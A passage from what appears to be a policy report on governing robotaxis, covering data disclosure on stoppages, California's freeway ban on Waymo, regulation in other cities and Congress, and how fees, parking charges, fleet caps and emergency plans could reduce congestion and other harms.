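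Without the durations of the stops, it is unclear how much they disrupted traffic. If the roughly 1,530 stops that ended with the car driving on by itself averaged three minutes, the cars stood still for about 76 hours in total, and the company mostly had a brief problem at dark junctions. If they averaged 20 minutes, the total was about 510 hours, and many stopped cars blocked traffic lanes in San Francisco for much of the evening.

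The cars' locations would show whether they stopped near fire stations, hospitals or bus routes. SFMTA also wants to know whether depots are close to places that emergency services need to reach, and whether cars tend to stop in the same spots. Planners could then choose evacuation routes that avoid those spots, or ask Waymo to keep its cars away from them.

Companies have some good reasons for keeping data secret. A full record of trips could reveal where individual passengers live and work. A map of every stop would show a rival which junctions Waymo's software handles poorly. Tesla similarly told the CPUC that details of its operating areas contain trade secrets. Waymo also says that stoppage records need expert review, because a car waiting in an ordinary jam can look like one that is stuck.

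These reasons are weaker for stoppages than for trips. Anyone on the pavement can see a robotaxi stopped in a public road, and its position doesn't reveal who is inside or where they are going. The need for expert review justifies looking at the records together, as SFMTA suggests, but not withholding them. If commercial secrecy is the real concern, the state could give the records to a city's emergency planners immediately and publish them a few months later.

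SFMTA has asked the commission to decide in advance which kinds of data are presumptively public, so that companies can't contest each request separately. It warns that the alternative is years of litigation, citing more than a decade of disputes over ride-hailing data. The records stay secret during a dispute, so companies benefit from the delay itself. The agency wants the commission to rule on stoppage data first.

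### The freeway ban

In November 2026, the DMV acted much faster than the state had on data. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways.

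California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department said the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and said it was working with the state to resume freeway service. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so the company would need a person behind the wheel to test on the state's freeways.

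The DMV acted within six days of the Highway 101 incident, while Waymo's last expansion took more than six months to approve. The DMV could act before a crash happened, and without proving that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers on average. Road workers have good reason to welcome that power, because a car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed can kill someone the first time it happens.

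The ban also affected people outside California. Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV's order had no force in the other states (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but the cars share software, so a fault that one regulator identifies is likely to exist everywhere. For now, Miami and Austin have the same restriction as San Francisco, even though they can't regulate Waymo themselves.

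A freeway ban can increase traffic on local streets. A robotaxi that would have crossed the city on Highway 101 must now use streets with more pedestrians and buses, although some passengers will give up the trip because it takes too long. Nobody has measured how many miles have moved onto local streets. The DMV made the decision and didn't have to consider this effect, though San Francisco's transport department would have.

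Transport officials in San Diego renewed their call for local control of driverless vehicles after the ban and an incident at one of the city's trolley stations, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026).

### New York and Washington, D.C.

In New York, unlike in Texas, robotaxis can't carry paying passengers until the legislature changes state law, which was written on the assumption that every car has a driver. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial services in places outside New York City where companies could show local support. She withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Waymo's permit to test in New York City with a specialist behind the wheel lapsed on 31 March.

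Opponents in New York could keep robotaxis out by preventing a vote, without proving that the cars were harmful, whereas San Francisco had to persuade a state agency to stop what existing rules allowed. The legal starting point mattered more than the evidence on traffic or safety, which was the same in both places. If New York does allow robotaxis, it can settle terms on data, depots and emergency access while companies are still seeking permission to operate. Meanwhile, New Yorkers go without whatever safety benefit the cars would bring.

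Washington, D.C. has no state government above it, so its council can regulate both the cars and the streets. Several companies were testing there in early 2026 and intended to start service once it became legal, according to Buckley and colleagues. The city's transport department commissioned their study to help it write its rules.

This kind of preparation has trouble keeping up with the growth of robotaxis. Buckley and colleagues did most of their research between July 2024 and March 2025 and published the study in April 2026, warning that some of their information may already be dated. Waymo's weekly rides roughly doubled in the year before publication. The District's independence is also limited because Congress can overturn its laws.

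### London and Wuhan

In Britain, the national government decides whether a car is safe enough to drive itself under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A company that wants to run a taxi-like service under the Act's permit scheme also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The government must also consult emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially.

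Transport for London runs the city's buses and main roads as well as licensing its taxis, so if it agrees to a robotaxi service that delays the buses, it has to deal with the result. San Francisco's transport agency has similar duties but can only send comments to the CPUC. The British system requires an authority responsible for traffic to make a decision before the cars arrive, although that authority can still consent to a service that causes congestion.

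China's national government sets the general rules for robotaxis and leaves many decisions to cities. Under national rules from 2021, local authorities choose the roads on which companies may test. A trial guide issued by the Ministry of Transport in December 2023 limits robotaxis to places where traffic conditions are good and safety is controllable. A taxi may run without a safety operator on board only if the city government agrees, and only in areas the city has designated. The company must also have at least one remote safety operator for every three cars.

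Baidu runs more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so that ratio would require over 300 operators on duty if every car were out. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty in February 2026 and would have needed 1,000 for its fleet at the time. Staffing at that level would remove most of the queue in a blackout, but also much of the saving from having no driver. It isn't clear how strictly Chinese cities apply the ratio. Pony.ai claims that 100 cars need only three people for daily operations, which would be far below the ratio if those three include remote operators.

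Wuhan also shows the limits of such a rule. The mass stoppage of March 2026 left passengers stranded on an expressway, even though the city had plenty of power over the service. Police suspected a system failure, and extra remote staff can't help much if the system that connects them to the cars has failed.

### Bills in Congress

San Francisco has also looked to the federal government for help. According to Pho, Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district lies south of the city, proposed federal standards on 28 July 2026 to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through active crime scenes and holding up traffic at junctions. Mayor Lurie publicly supported the bill. In *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports that the city's transit and public safety officials did too, and calls Lurie's support a notable step for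 a mayor who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city.

A federal standard would protect people in Texas and Florida, whose cities can't make their own rules. But if NHTSA set a standard for how a robotaxi responds to a fire engine, California might no longer be able to apply a stricter one. Mullin's bill could avoid this by stating that its standards are a minimum.

Other proposals would preempt the states more directly. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but it never became law. Representative Robert Latta, a Republican from Ohio, put forward a new version in early 2026. It would require companies to prepare a documented argument that their cars are safe, and would bar states from setting their own rules for how automated driving systems perform. It would also let each manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year from federal design standards, instead of 2,500, a change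 that matters most for cars without a steering wheel.

Under such a law, Waymo could argue that California's freeway ban was a rule about performance, since the DMV was responding to how the cars handled construction zones. A court might disagree and treat the ban as a decision about who may use the state's roads. But the uncertainty alone could make a state slower to act, and no federal agency stopped Waymo's freeway service in the six days the DMV took to do so. Rules on parking, zoning and taxi licensing would be easier to defend, because they don't depend on how the software drives.

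### Local control or one set of rules?

The best argument for local control is that the harms are local. An ambulance delayed in San Francisco is a problem for the city's fire department, but passengers in the robotaxis the CPUC regulates don't notice it. City staff know which streets lead to hospitals and which alleys run behind bedrooms. A few dozen robotaxis in Denver also don't need the same rules as more than 1,000 in the Bay Area. And a state agency that hears mostly from companies and passengers may give too little weight to everyone else, as the CPUC's list of interests suggests.

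One argument against letting each city regulate robotaxis is that they often cross city boundaries. Los Angeles County has 88 cities, and a short ride can pass through Los Angeles, Culver City and Santa Monica. If each city had a one in ten chance of refusing robotaxis, independently of the others, the chance that all five cities on a route would allow them would be only 59 percent (0.9⁵). The car might also have to follow five speed limits for automated vehicles and five sets of reporting rules. City rules would be much more fragmented than the existing state rules. Buckley and colleagues found that several earlier studies treat even the patchwork of state rules as a persistent problem, and that some call for a federal baseline with uniform state laws.

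Cities can also ignore costs that fall on others. A wealthy suburb could accept the rides but ban the depots, which would then go to poorer neighbours. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers have an interest in keeping robotaxis out, and they can influence a city council more easily than Congress. Waymo can lobby at every level, so moving the decision to another level of government changes who has the advantage but doesn't make the decision neutral.

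Many cities also lack the staff to work on robotaxis. NACTO reports that they usually pay for this work out of general funds and take people off other projects. It also warns that as fleets grow, firefighters will struggle to learn a different emergency procedure for each company. Although NACTO wants more power for cities, that is a reason for a state or federal standard that would let firefighters move any stranded robotaxi the same way in any city.

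Much of the disagreement goes away if the state and cities decide different things. Software should meet the same driving standard in Culver City as in Los Angeles, because pedestrians are equally vulnerable in both. Emergency controls and data formats should also be uniform. But the state has little reason to decide where a car waits at night in Westchester, or whether it may use a street full of buses at 5 p.m. Delivery companies already cope with parking and loading rules that differ from city to city, and a robotaxi can store local rules in its map.

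The power to limit fleet size is the hardest to assign to a level of government. Congestion depends on the total number of cars in a region, so a limit in one city could move idle cars across its border. A state could set the limit, but the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo start service in San Francisco without one. A regional body that covers most of the trips would be better suited to set it, if it had data on where the cars go.

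## Which fees and rules could reduce the harm?

Companies respond to a fee by reducing whatever they are charged for. Most ride-hailing taxes are based on the number of rides or the fare, so a company that halves its empty driving still owes the same tax.

### What each fee rewards

Waymo's average ride up to December 2025 involved 6.25 miles of driving, 2.9 of them empty. For that ride, a fee of 50 cents per trip would raise the same amount as a fee of about 17 cents per empty mile (0.50 ÷ 2.9 = 0.172) or 8 cents on every mile. If one mile in five were on a crowded street at a busy hour, a charge of 40 cents for each of those miles would also raise 50 cents.

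| Fee | Average ride | If the company halves its empty miles | If it avoids crowded streets and hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per trip | 50¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| 8 cents per mile | 50¢ | 38¢ | 50¢ |
| 17 cents per empty mile | 50¢ | 25¢ | 50¢ |
| 40 cents per mile on crowded streets | 50¢ | 38¢ | 0¢ |

A saving of 25 cents a ride could change how a company runs its fleet. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, puts the running cost of an ordinary electric car at about 13 cents a kilometre, or 21 cents a mile, so the empty-mile fee would nearly double the cost of driving empty. Suppose moving a car five miles to a busier district would bring in an extra $1.50. Without the fee, the drive costs $1.05, so the company sends the car. With the fee, the drive costs $1.91, so the company leaves the car where it is.

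The same fee could hurt people in outlying districts. A passenger who rides to the edge of the city may leave the car six miles from its next customer, which adds about a dollar in fees. The company could raise the fare for such trips or stop serving the area. A fee per trip doesn't have this effect, but it raises the price of short, cheap rides by the largest percentage.

There is also a more basic objection to charging only for empty miles. If the aim is to make companies and passengers take delay into account, every mile on the same street at the same hour should carry the same charge. The Open Plans report, as quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026), points out that empty and occupied miles burden the road about equally, and that the empty ones bring no transport benefit. But passengers already weigh that benefit when they decide whether to pay the fare, so the charge does not need to reflect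 it.

A charge that varies by time and place targets congestion best, but it is the hardest to run because the city needs to know where each car was and when. A fee per empty mile needs only the monthly totals that companies already file in California, though someone would have to audit those totals once fees depended on them.

### Why parking and driving need a joint price

A fee on empty miles gives a company a reason to park its cars between trips. If kerb space is free, more of them will wait outside people's homes. In June 2026 about 530 of Waymo's cars in California were between passengers at any time, and perhaps 310 of those were parked. Parking the rest would take about 220 more spaces. That is a small number for the whole state, but residents of Westchester would have noticed the extra cars parked there.

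High parking prices can add to traffic by making it cheaper for driverless cars to keep moving than to park. Millard-Ball calculated that cruising in a driverless electric car in downtown San Francisco costs $1.98 an hour at 8.7 miles an hour, the average speed on the main downtown streets in the afternoon rush. On slower streets, at about 1.2 miles an hour, it costs 48 cents an hour. If parking costs $4 an hour, the city would have to add a charge of $3.52 an hour to make this slower cruising as expensive as parking.

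The next table works out the choice for a robotaxi with ten minutes to wait, using the 8.7-mile-an-hour figure.

| Policy | Ten minutes parked | Ten minutes cruising |
|---|---|---|
| Parking at $4 an hour, no road fee | 67¢ | 33¢ |
| Parking at $4 an hour, 17¢ per empty mile | 67¢ | 58¢ |
| Free parking, 17¢ per empty mile | 0¢ | 58¢ |
| $4 an hour for using the street, parked or moving | 67¢ | $1.00 |

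In the second row the car still cruises, because driving costs 58 cents, including the fee on empty miles, while parking costs 67 cents. Cruising more slowly would cost even less, because a per-mile fee adds little when a car covers few miles. Millard-Ball therefore proposes a charge for each hour a car occupies the street, whether parked or moving, plus a charge per mile for the other costs of driving. A surcharge on empty cars could be added. The company then couldn't save money by moving a car between the kerb and traffic.

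Millard-Ball also simulated how cruising would affect traffic. Each car turned onto the slowest street at every junction, unless that street had completely jammed. With 4,000 such cars downtown, their speed fell below 2 kilometres an hour. Cruising was the cheapest option for 40 percent of trips, and total driving to, from and within the area more than doubled, mostly because people made more car trips when their cars could wait cheaply.

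This is a worst case for private self-driving cars, whose owners would otherwise pay for parking all day. A robotaxi company loses fares if its cars are stuck in a jam they caused, and Waymo's cars in California already seem to park for more than half of their waiting time. Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet is also less than a third of 4,000 cars. The price comparison still applies to robotaxis, so a city that raises parking charges without addressing empty miles should expect more cruising.

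Other remedies also have problems. A ban on cruising is hard to enforce because an officer can't tell a circling car from one on its way to a customer. Millard-Ball objects to cheap car parks at the edge of the centre because they would make driving to the centre even cheaper. That objection is weaker for robotaxis, since their passengers don't pay for parking, but each car would have to drive to the edge and back.

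### San Francisco's tax on fares

San Francisco already taxes robotaxi rides, along with Uber and Lyft rides. According to the San Francisco Treasurer's *Traffic Congestion Mitigation Tax (TCM)*, the city has charged 3.25 percent of the fare since 2020, or 1.5 percent if the passenger asks to share the ride with strangers. The tax applies to the part of the trip inside the city. Until the end of 2024, the city taxed all rides in zero-emission cars at the lower rate, so the tax on an unshared ride in one of Waymo's electric cars has since risen from 1.5 to 3.25 percent. State law allows the city to bring the discount back, according to Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 5446*.

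On a $20 ride the tax is 65 cents. It rises when fares rise at busy times, so it works as a rough congestion charge. But a robotaxi company that halved its fares would halve the tax on each ride while putting at least as many cars on the road, and driving without a passenger adds nothing to the tax. The tax began less than three months before the pandemic cut traffic, so its own effect on traffic is nearly impossible to isolate.

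After a small deduction for administration, half of the tax revenue goes to the city's public transport and half to street safety. By December 2024, SFCTA had committed $29.1 million to measures that non-users can see, such as protected bicycle lanes, painted safety zones and speed humps. The tax runs until 2045.

In November 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition L, a further tax of 1 to 4.5 percent on what ride-hailing and robotaxi companies earn in the city above $500,000 (Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition L*). It never took effect. The measure would be void if a rival business tax reform passed with more votes (official summary, City of San Francisco's *Additional Business Tax on Transportation Network Companies and Autonomous Vehicle Businesses*, 2024), and the rival did.

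### What Chicago's trip tax achieved

The best evidence on how passengers respond to a fee comes from Chicago. Until January 2020, the city charged 72 cents for every ride-hailing trip. According to the City of Chicago's *Congestion Pricing*, the new fee for an unshared trip was $3.00 if it started or ended downtown and $1.25 elsewhere. The fee for a shared downtown trip was $1.25. The downtown rates applied on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m.

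*The Effects of Targeted Platform Taxes* (Leccese, 2025) compared the change in prices and rides after that date with the change over the same weeks a year earlier, to account for the usual changes after the holidays. The price of an unshared downtown ride rose by about 12 percent, from roughly $19.20 to $21.50, so passengers paid essentially the whole tax. They took 10.6 percent fewer of these rides. Shared downtown rides rose by 25.6 percent, from a much smaller base. Taxi pick-ups hardly changed, although taxis did not pay the tax.

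A separate analysis, *Impacts of congestion pricing on ride-hailing ridership*, found similar effects, with total trips down 7.1 percent. It estimates that a 10 percent rise in price reduces downtown rides by about 4.8 percent. If Waymo's passengers responded the same way, a fee of 50 cents on a $20 ride would reduce rides by only 1.2 percent.

The tax reduced ride-hailing trips far more than it eased traffic. In *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2022) used GPS data from city buses to measure speeds on 59 stretches of downtown street, and found only a marginal improvement. This is mostly because ride-hailing is only part of downtown traffic. If it made up 15 percent, a figure chosen for illustration, then 7.1 percent fewer trips would remove about 1 percent of the traffic, and less if some passengers drove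 themselves instead. Leccese also found modest relief, and concludes that charging taxis and private cars too would work better.

These studies cover only the weeks before the pandemic, and people may adjust more over several years. Even so, a tax on robotaxis alone would probably have less effect on traffic than Chicago's did, because robotaxis are a smaller share of the cars on the road.

Chicago has since changed its rates. Charges for an unshared ride in the congestion zone now total $2.75, according to Uber's *New surcharges mandated by the City of Chicago* (2019, since updated). That is slightly less than in 2020, but the city enlarged the zone in January 2026 and the charge now applies at weekends too.

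### New York's congestion charge

New York charges private cars as well. Since January 2025, most drivers have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in the daytime, and less at night. Taxi passengers instead pay 75 cents a trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50. These per-trip fees are on top of a 2019 surcharge on taxi and app rides, which adds $2.75 to an ordinary Uber trip.

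Smith and Wansley note that travel times fell on the bridges and tunnels into lower Manhattan after New York's congestion charge began, though they think it is too early to predict where traffic will settle. Over the first year, about a tenth fewer vehicles entered the zone than the transport authority would have expected without the charge. Chicago's tax could not have had an effect of that size, because it did not apply to private cars. According to an Open Plans analysis reported by Streetsblog NYC (2025), private vehicles account for 80 percent of all miles driven in New York, and driving in the city grew by 16 percent between 2005 and 2023 while the population grew by 1.4 percent.

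The charge would need changes to suit robotaxis. A robotaxi giving 22 rides a day would pay $9 a day, or about 41 cents a ride, if the state treated it as a private car. It would pay $33 a day if it were charged the Uber rate and all its rides touched the zone. Neither amount would depend on how far the car drove inside the zone, so a robotaxi could circle Midtown empty all afternoon at no extra cost.

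### Fuel tax, road wear and pollution

Robotaxi operators also avoid fuel taxes and parking fees, which most other car owners pay. Abdelhalim's Eno Center for Transportation article, *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, estimates what Waymo's California fleet would have paid in 2025 if it had run on petrol and parked at meters between passengers. At 22 miles per gallon, typical of an SUV, its 66.7 million miles would have brought in over $2.7 million in fuel taxes. Parking for its 3.5 million hours between passengers would have cost $17 million to $27 million at downtown rates.

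The fuel figure equals about 4 cents a mile, or 25 cents for an average ride. It is a fair estimate for an SUV, but many ride-hailing drivers use hybrids, and at 50 miles per gallon the total would be about $1.2 million. California already charges most newer electric cars a little over $100 a year, which would recover less than $200,000 from a fleet of 1,429 cars.

The parking figure is much less certain. Abdelhalim assumes that none of the waiting was in designated parking spaces, whereas the Hunter College study reports that 58 percent of it was. Some of those spaces were free, and some of the waiting was at night or far from downtown. A moving car doesn't use a parking space either. It delays other people, and the cost of that delay could be higher or lower than a parking fee.

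Abdelhalim proposes charging commercial fleets by the mile, instead of the flat annual fee on electric cars in a bill before the House of Representatives. Waymo's cars averaged about 46,675 miles each in 2025, roughly four times what a typical California driver covers, so under a flat fee that driver would pay roughly four times as much per mile as Waymo. Smith and Wansley also favour charging by the mile in the long run. Hawaii, Oregon, Utah and Virginia already let electric car owners choose to pay by the mile, and Hawaii plans to make this compulsory in 2028.

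Smith and Wansley suggest adjusting the charge for weight, because batteries make electric cars heavier. But road wear is a weak reason to single out robotaxis. Engineers' rule of thumb is that road damage rises with the fourth power of the load on each axle. A loaded bus may carry 10 tonnes on one axle, compared with a little over one tonne for a Waymo, so the bus axle does more than 5,000 times as much damage. A charge based strictly on wear would cost robotaxis almost nothing and buses a great deal.

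To reduce pollution, Smith and Wansley want governments to require all robotaxis to run on electricity or another alternative to petrol. California will require this of automated vehicles from model year 2031, but Smith and Wansley see no reason to wait. The rule would change little today, because Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all use electric cars, but it would stop a later rival from undercutting them with cheaper petrol cars. They prefer to address dust from tyres and brakes, and emissions from power stations, through rules that treat all vehicles alike.

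### Caps on the number of cars

A cap on the number of cars limits traffic directly, whatever passengers are willing to pay. New York stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars in August 2018, with an exception for cars that take wheelchairs. The cap clearly held numbers down. When the city briefly opened licences to electric cars in October 2023, thousands of drivers applied within weeks.

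The cap's effect on traffic is much less clear. Ubers and Lyfts in New York drive a smaller share of their miles empty than those elsewhere, as one would expect under a cap, but the city is also denser. New York also introduced a minimum pay rule for drivers and the surcharge on rides in early 2019, and the pandemic followed a year later. Simply comparing the years before and after the cap can't separate its effect from the effects of these other changes.

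The city also tried to limit empty driving. In 2019 its taxi commission ordered the large ride-hailing companies to cut the share of time their cars spent empty in the busiest part of Manhattan from about 41 to 31 percent. Uber sued, and a judge struck the rule down that December. The pay rule had a similar aim, because it made companies pay drivers more per trip when cars spent more time empty. Uber and Lyft responded by locking some drivers out of their apps at quiet times. Locked-out drivers may still circle the block, but that time no longer counts. A robotaxi company could record a car as out of service while it drove to a depot, so any limit or fee on empty miles should cover every mile the car drives without a passenger.

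Smith and Wansley explain that cities capped taxi numbers to reduce congestion and protect drivers' pay, but that the caps left established firms with little incentive to innovate. When American cities deregulated taxis between the 1960s and 1980s, fares rose and service got worse, and most of the large cities brought regulation back. Smith and Wansley want open entry for robotaxis because they fear that one company will dominate. A fixed number of permits would help whichever company got them first.

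A cap could instead let a fleet grow only if its cars carry passengers for a large enough share of their miles. A threshold of 55 percent would have let Waymo, but not Zoox, expand in California in the first half of 2026, because new services drive more of their miles without passengers. A city would therefore need to exempt small fleets for a year or two. Empty miles per ride would also be a better measure than the share of miles with passengers, because longer rides alone can raise that share.

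The number of cars is a crude measure of traffic, because a robotaxi that works day and night drives far more than a car with one driver, and a company facing a cap has a strong incentive to keep each car moving. But New York's exception for accessible cars is worth copying, because it would reward companies for providing them, which Waymo and Zoox have so far left to others.

### Limits on where robotaxis drive and stop

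Open Plans suggests limiting robotaxis in dense commercial districts with good public transport, where an extra car delays the most people and passengers have the best alternatives. But if Ubers can still enter, many passengers will switch to them, and the district will have nearly as much traffic as before. The limit should apply to both robotaxis and Ubers, perhaps only at busy hours, with exceptions for passengers who can't easily use a bus or train.

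Open Plans also wants more pick-up and drop-off zones. If each stop takes a minute and a half and a space is in use 60 percent of the time, one former parking space can serve 24 stops an hour. That would keep many cars out of bicycle lanes. Passengers have to walk a little further, and the city loses the parking revenue. Use of the zones is easier to enforce for robotaxis than for thousands of separate drivers, because a company can program its cars to stop there.

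Cities have more power over depots. NACTO advises them to use their approval of charging sites to obtain data on fleet performance. Cities could also set conditions before a site opens, such as a limit on arrivals per hour at night. This would suit neighbours better than a limit on chargers, because each arrival can wake somebody. A noise limit should apply to the loudest moment as well as the average.

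NACTO recommends studying what robotaxis cost the city, including the time firefighters spend on training and stuck cars, and setting fees to recover that cost. The fees would pay for the work, but they would reduce the number of stuck cars only if each incident raised a company's bill.

### Emergencies and large events

San Francisco's transport agency has asked the state to make companies write emergency plans that grow with their fleets. In the blackout of December 2025, somebody had to fetch 62 to 64 of the 829 robotaxis that drove in the affected area, or nearly 8 percent. If all 1,200 of Waymo's Bay Area cars were caught in a similar event, about 90 would need fetching. To clear them in two hours, the company would need about 23 crews, if each crew could recover one car every half hour. A useful plan would include the number of crews needed, and a drill would test whether they could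 reach the cars.

Smith and Wansley would also require companies to keep enough cars for emergencies. If a city came to depend on robotaxis for evacuations, a cap that reduced everyday traffic could leave it with too few cars to move people out.

For planned events, NACTO advises cities to agree on pick-up and drop-off arrangements with companies in advance. On the Fourth of July, San Francisco could have kept robotaxis out of the Presidio and had them meet passengers at its edge. A minimum battery level for cars entering the area would also have helped. A car that enters with 30 percent charge can wait for roughly nine hours, compared with three hours at 10 percent. Neither rule would cost a company much, since each would apply on only a few days a year.

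### When only robotaxis pay

The main objection to robotaxi fees is that an ordinary car causes the same delay and pays nothing. Smith and Wansley therefore criticise San Francisco's tax, which covers ride-hailing and robotaxis but not private cars. They would rather charge every form of travel for the costs it imposes on others. If that isn't possible, they would prefer a charge on all motor vehicles, then one on all fleets, then one on all automated vehicles, and only as a last resort one on robotaxis alone. Where a charge covers only some vehicles, they would start it below the full cost those vehicles impose on others and raise it as their market share grows.

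The figures for an average ride in June 2026 support this order. If a fee moves a passenger from a Waymo to an Uber, the city avoids only about 0.2 miles of driving and loses the robotaxi's lower crash risk, which would be hard to justify. If the passenger drives their own car instead, the city avoids 2.8 miles but still loses the safety benefit. The fee removes the whole 6.7 miles only if the passenger walks, stays at home or takes a bus. A robotaxi fee should therefore be no higher than the fee on an Uber that drives as many miles on the same streets.

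Starting with robotaxis may still make political sense because, as Millard-Ball points out, a new charge meets less opposition when hardly anybody has to pay it yet. A city could also use a fee on a few companies to test the equipment and prices before extending them to everyone. The risk is that the city never extends the fee, leaving most traffic uncharged.

Fees are also harder on people with little money. Smith and Wansley suggest returning the revenue to households, so that someone who travels an average amount by car roughly breaks even and someone who cycles receives more than they pay.

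### Would fees cost lives?

If robotaxis crash less than human drivers, a fee that slows their growth could leave more people hurt, though a small fee would have a small effect. If riders responded to price as they did in Chicago, a fee of 50 cents a trip would cut Waymo's half a million weekly rides by about 6,000, or 312,000 a year. At the crash rates Waymo publishes, there would be about six more injury crashes a year nationwide if all those passengers took human-driven ride-hailing instead, three more if they drove themselves, and one or two fewer if they walked or took the bus. The fee would raise nearly $13 million a year, which could plausibly prevent more injuries than the fee caused if it were spent on safer crossings.

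A large fee is harder to defend. It might keep a company from entering a city, and the Chicago studies can't measure that effect. The external benefit could also be larger than the fee. Waymo reports about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If each crash costs society $150,000, an illustrative figure, replacing a human-driven mile with a Waymo mile avoids about 47 cents of harm, well above the 8 cents a mile in the worked example.

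There is still a case for charging robotaxis, since their empty miles don't replace human driving and passengers who switch from buses bring no such benefit. A more direct approach is to make human drivers pay for the risk they impose, which Smith and Wansley would do by raising the minimum liability insurance for every vehicle. South Carolina requires drivers to carry only $25,000 of cover for a single injury, while Nevada requires $5 million from companies that test automated cars.
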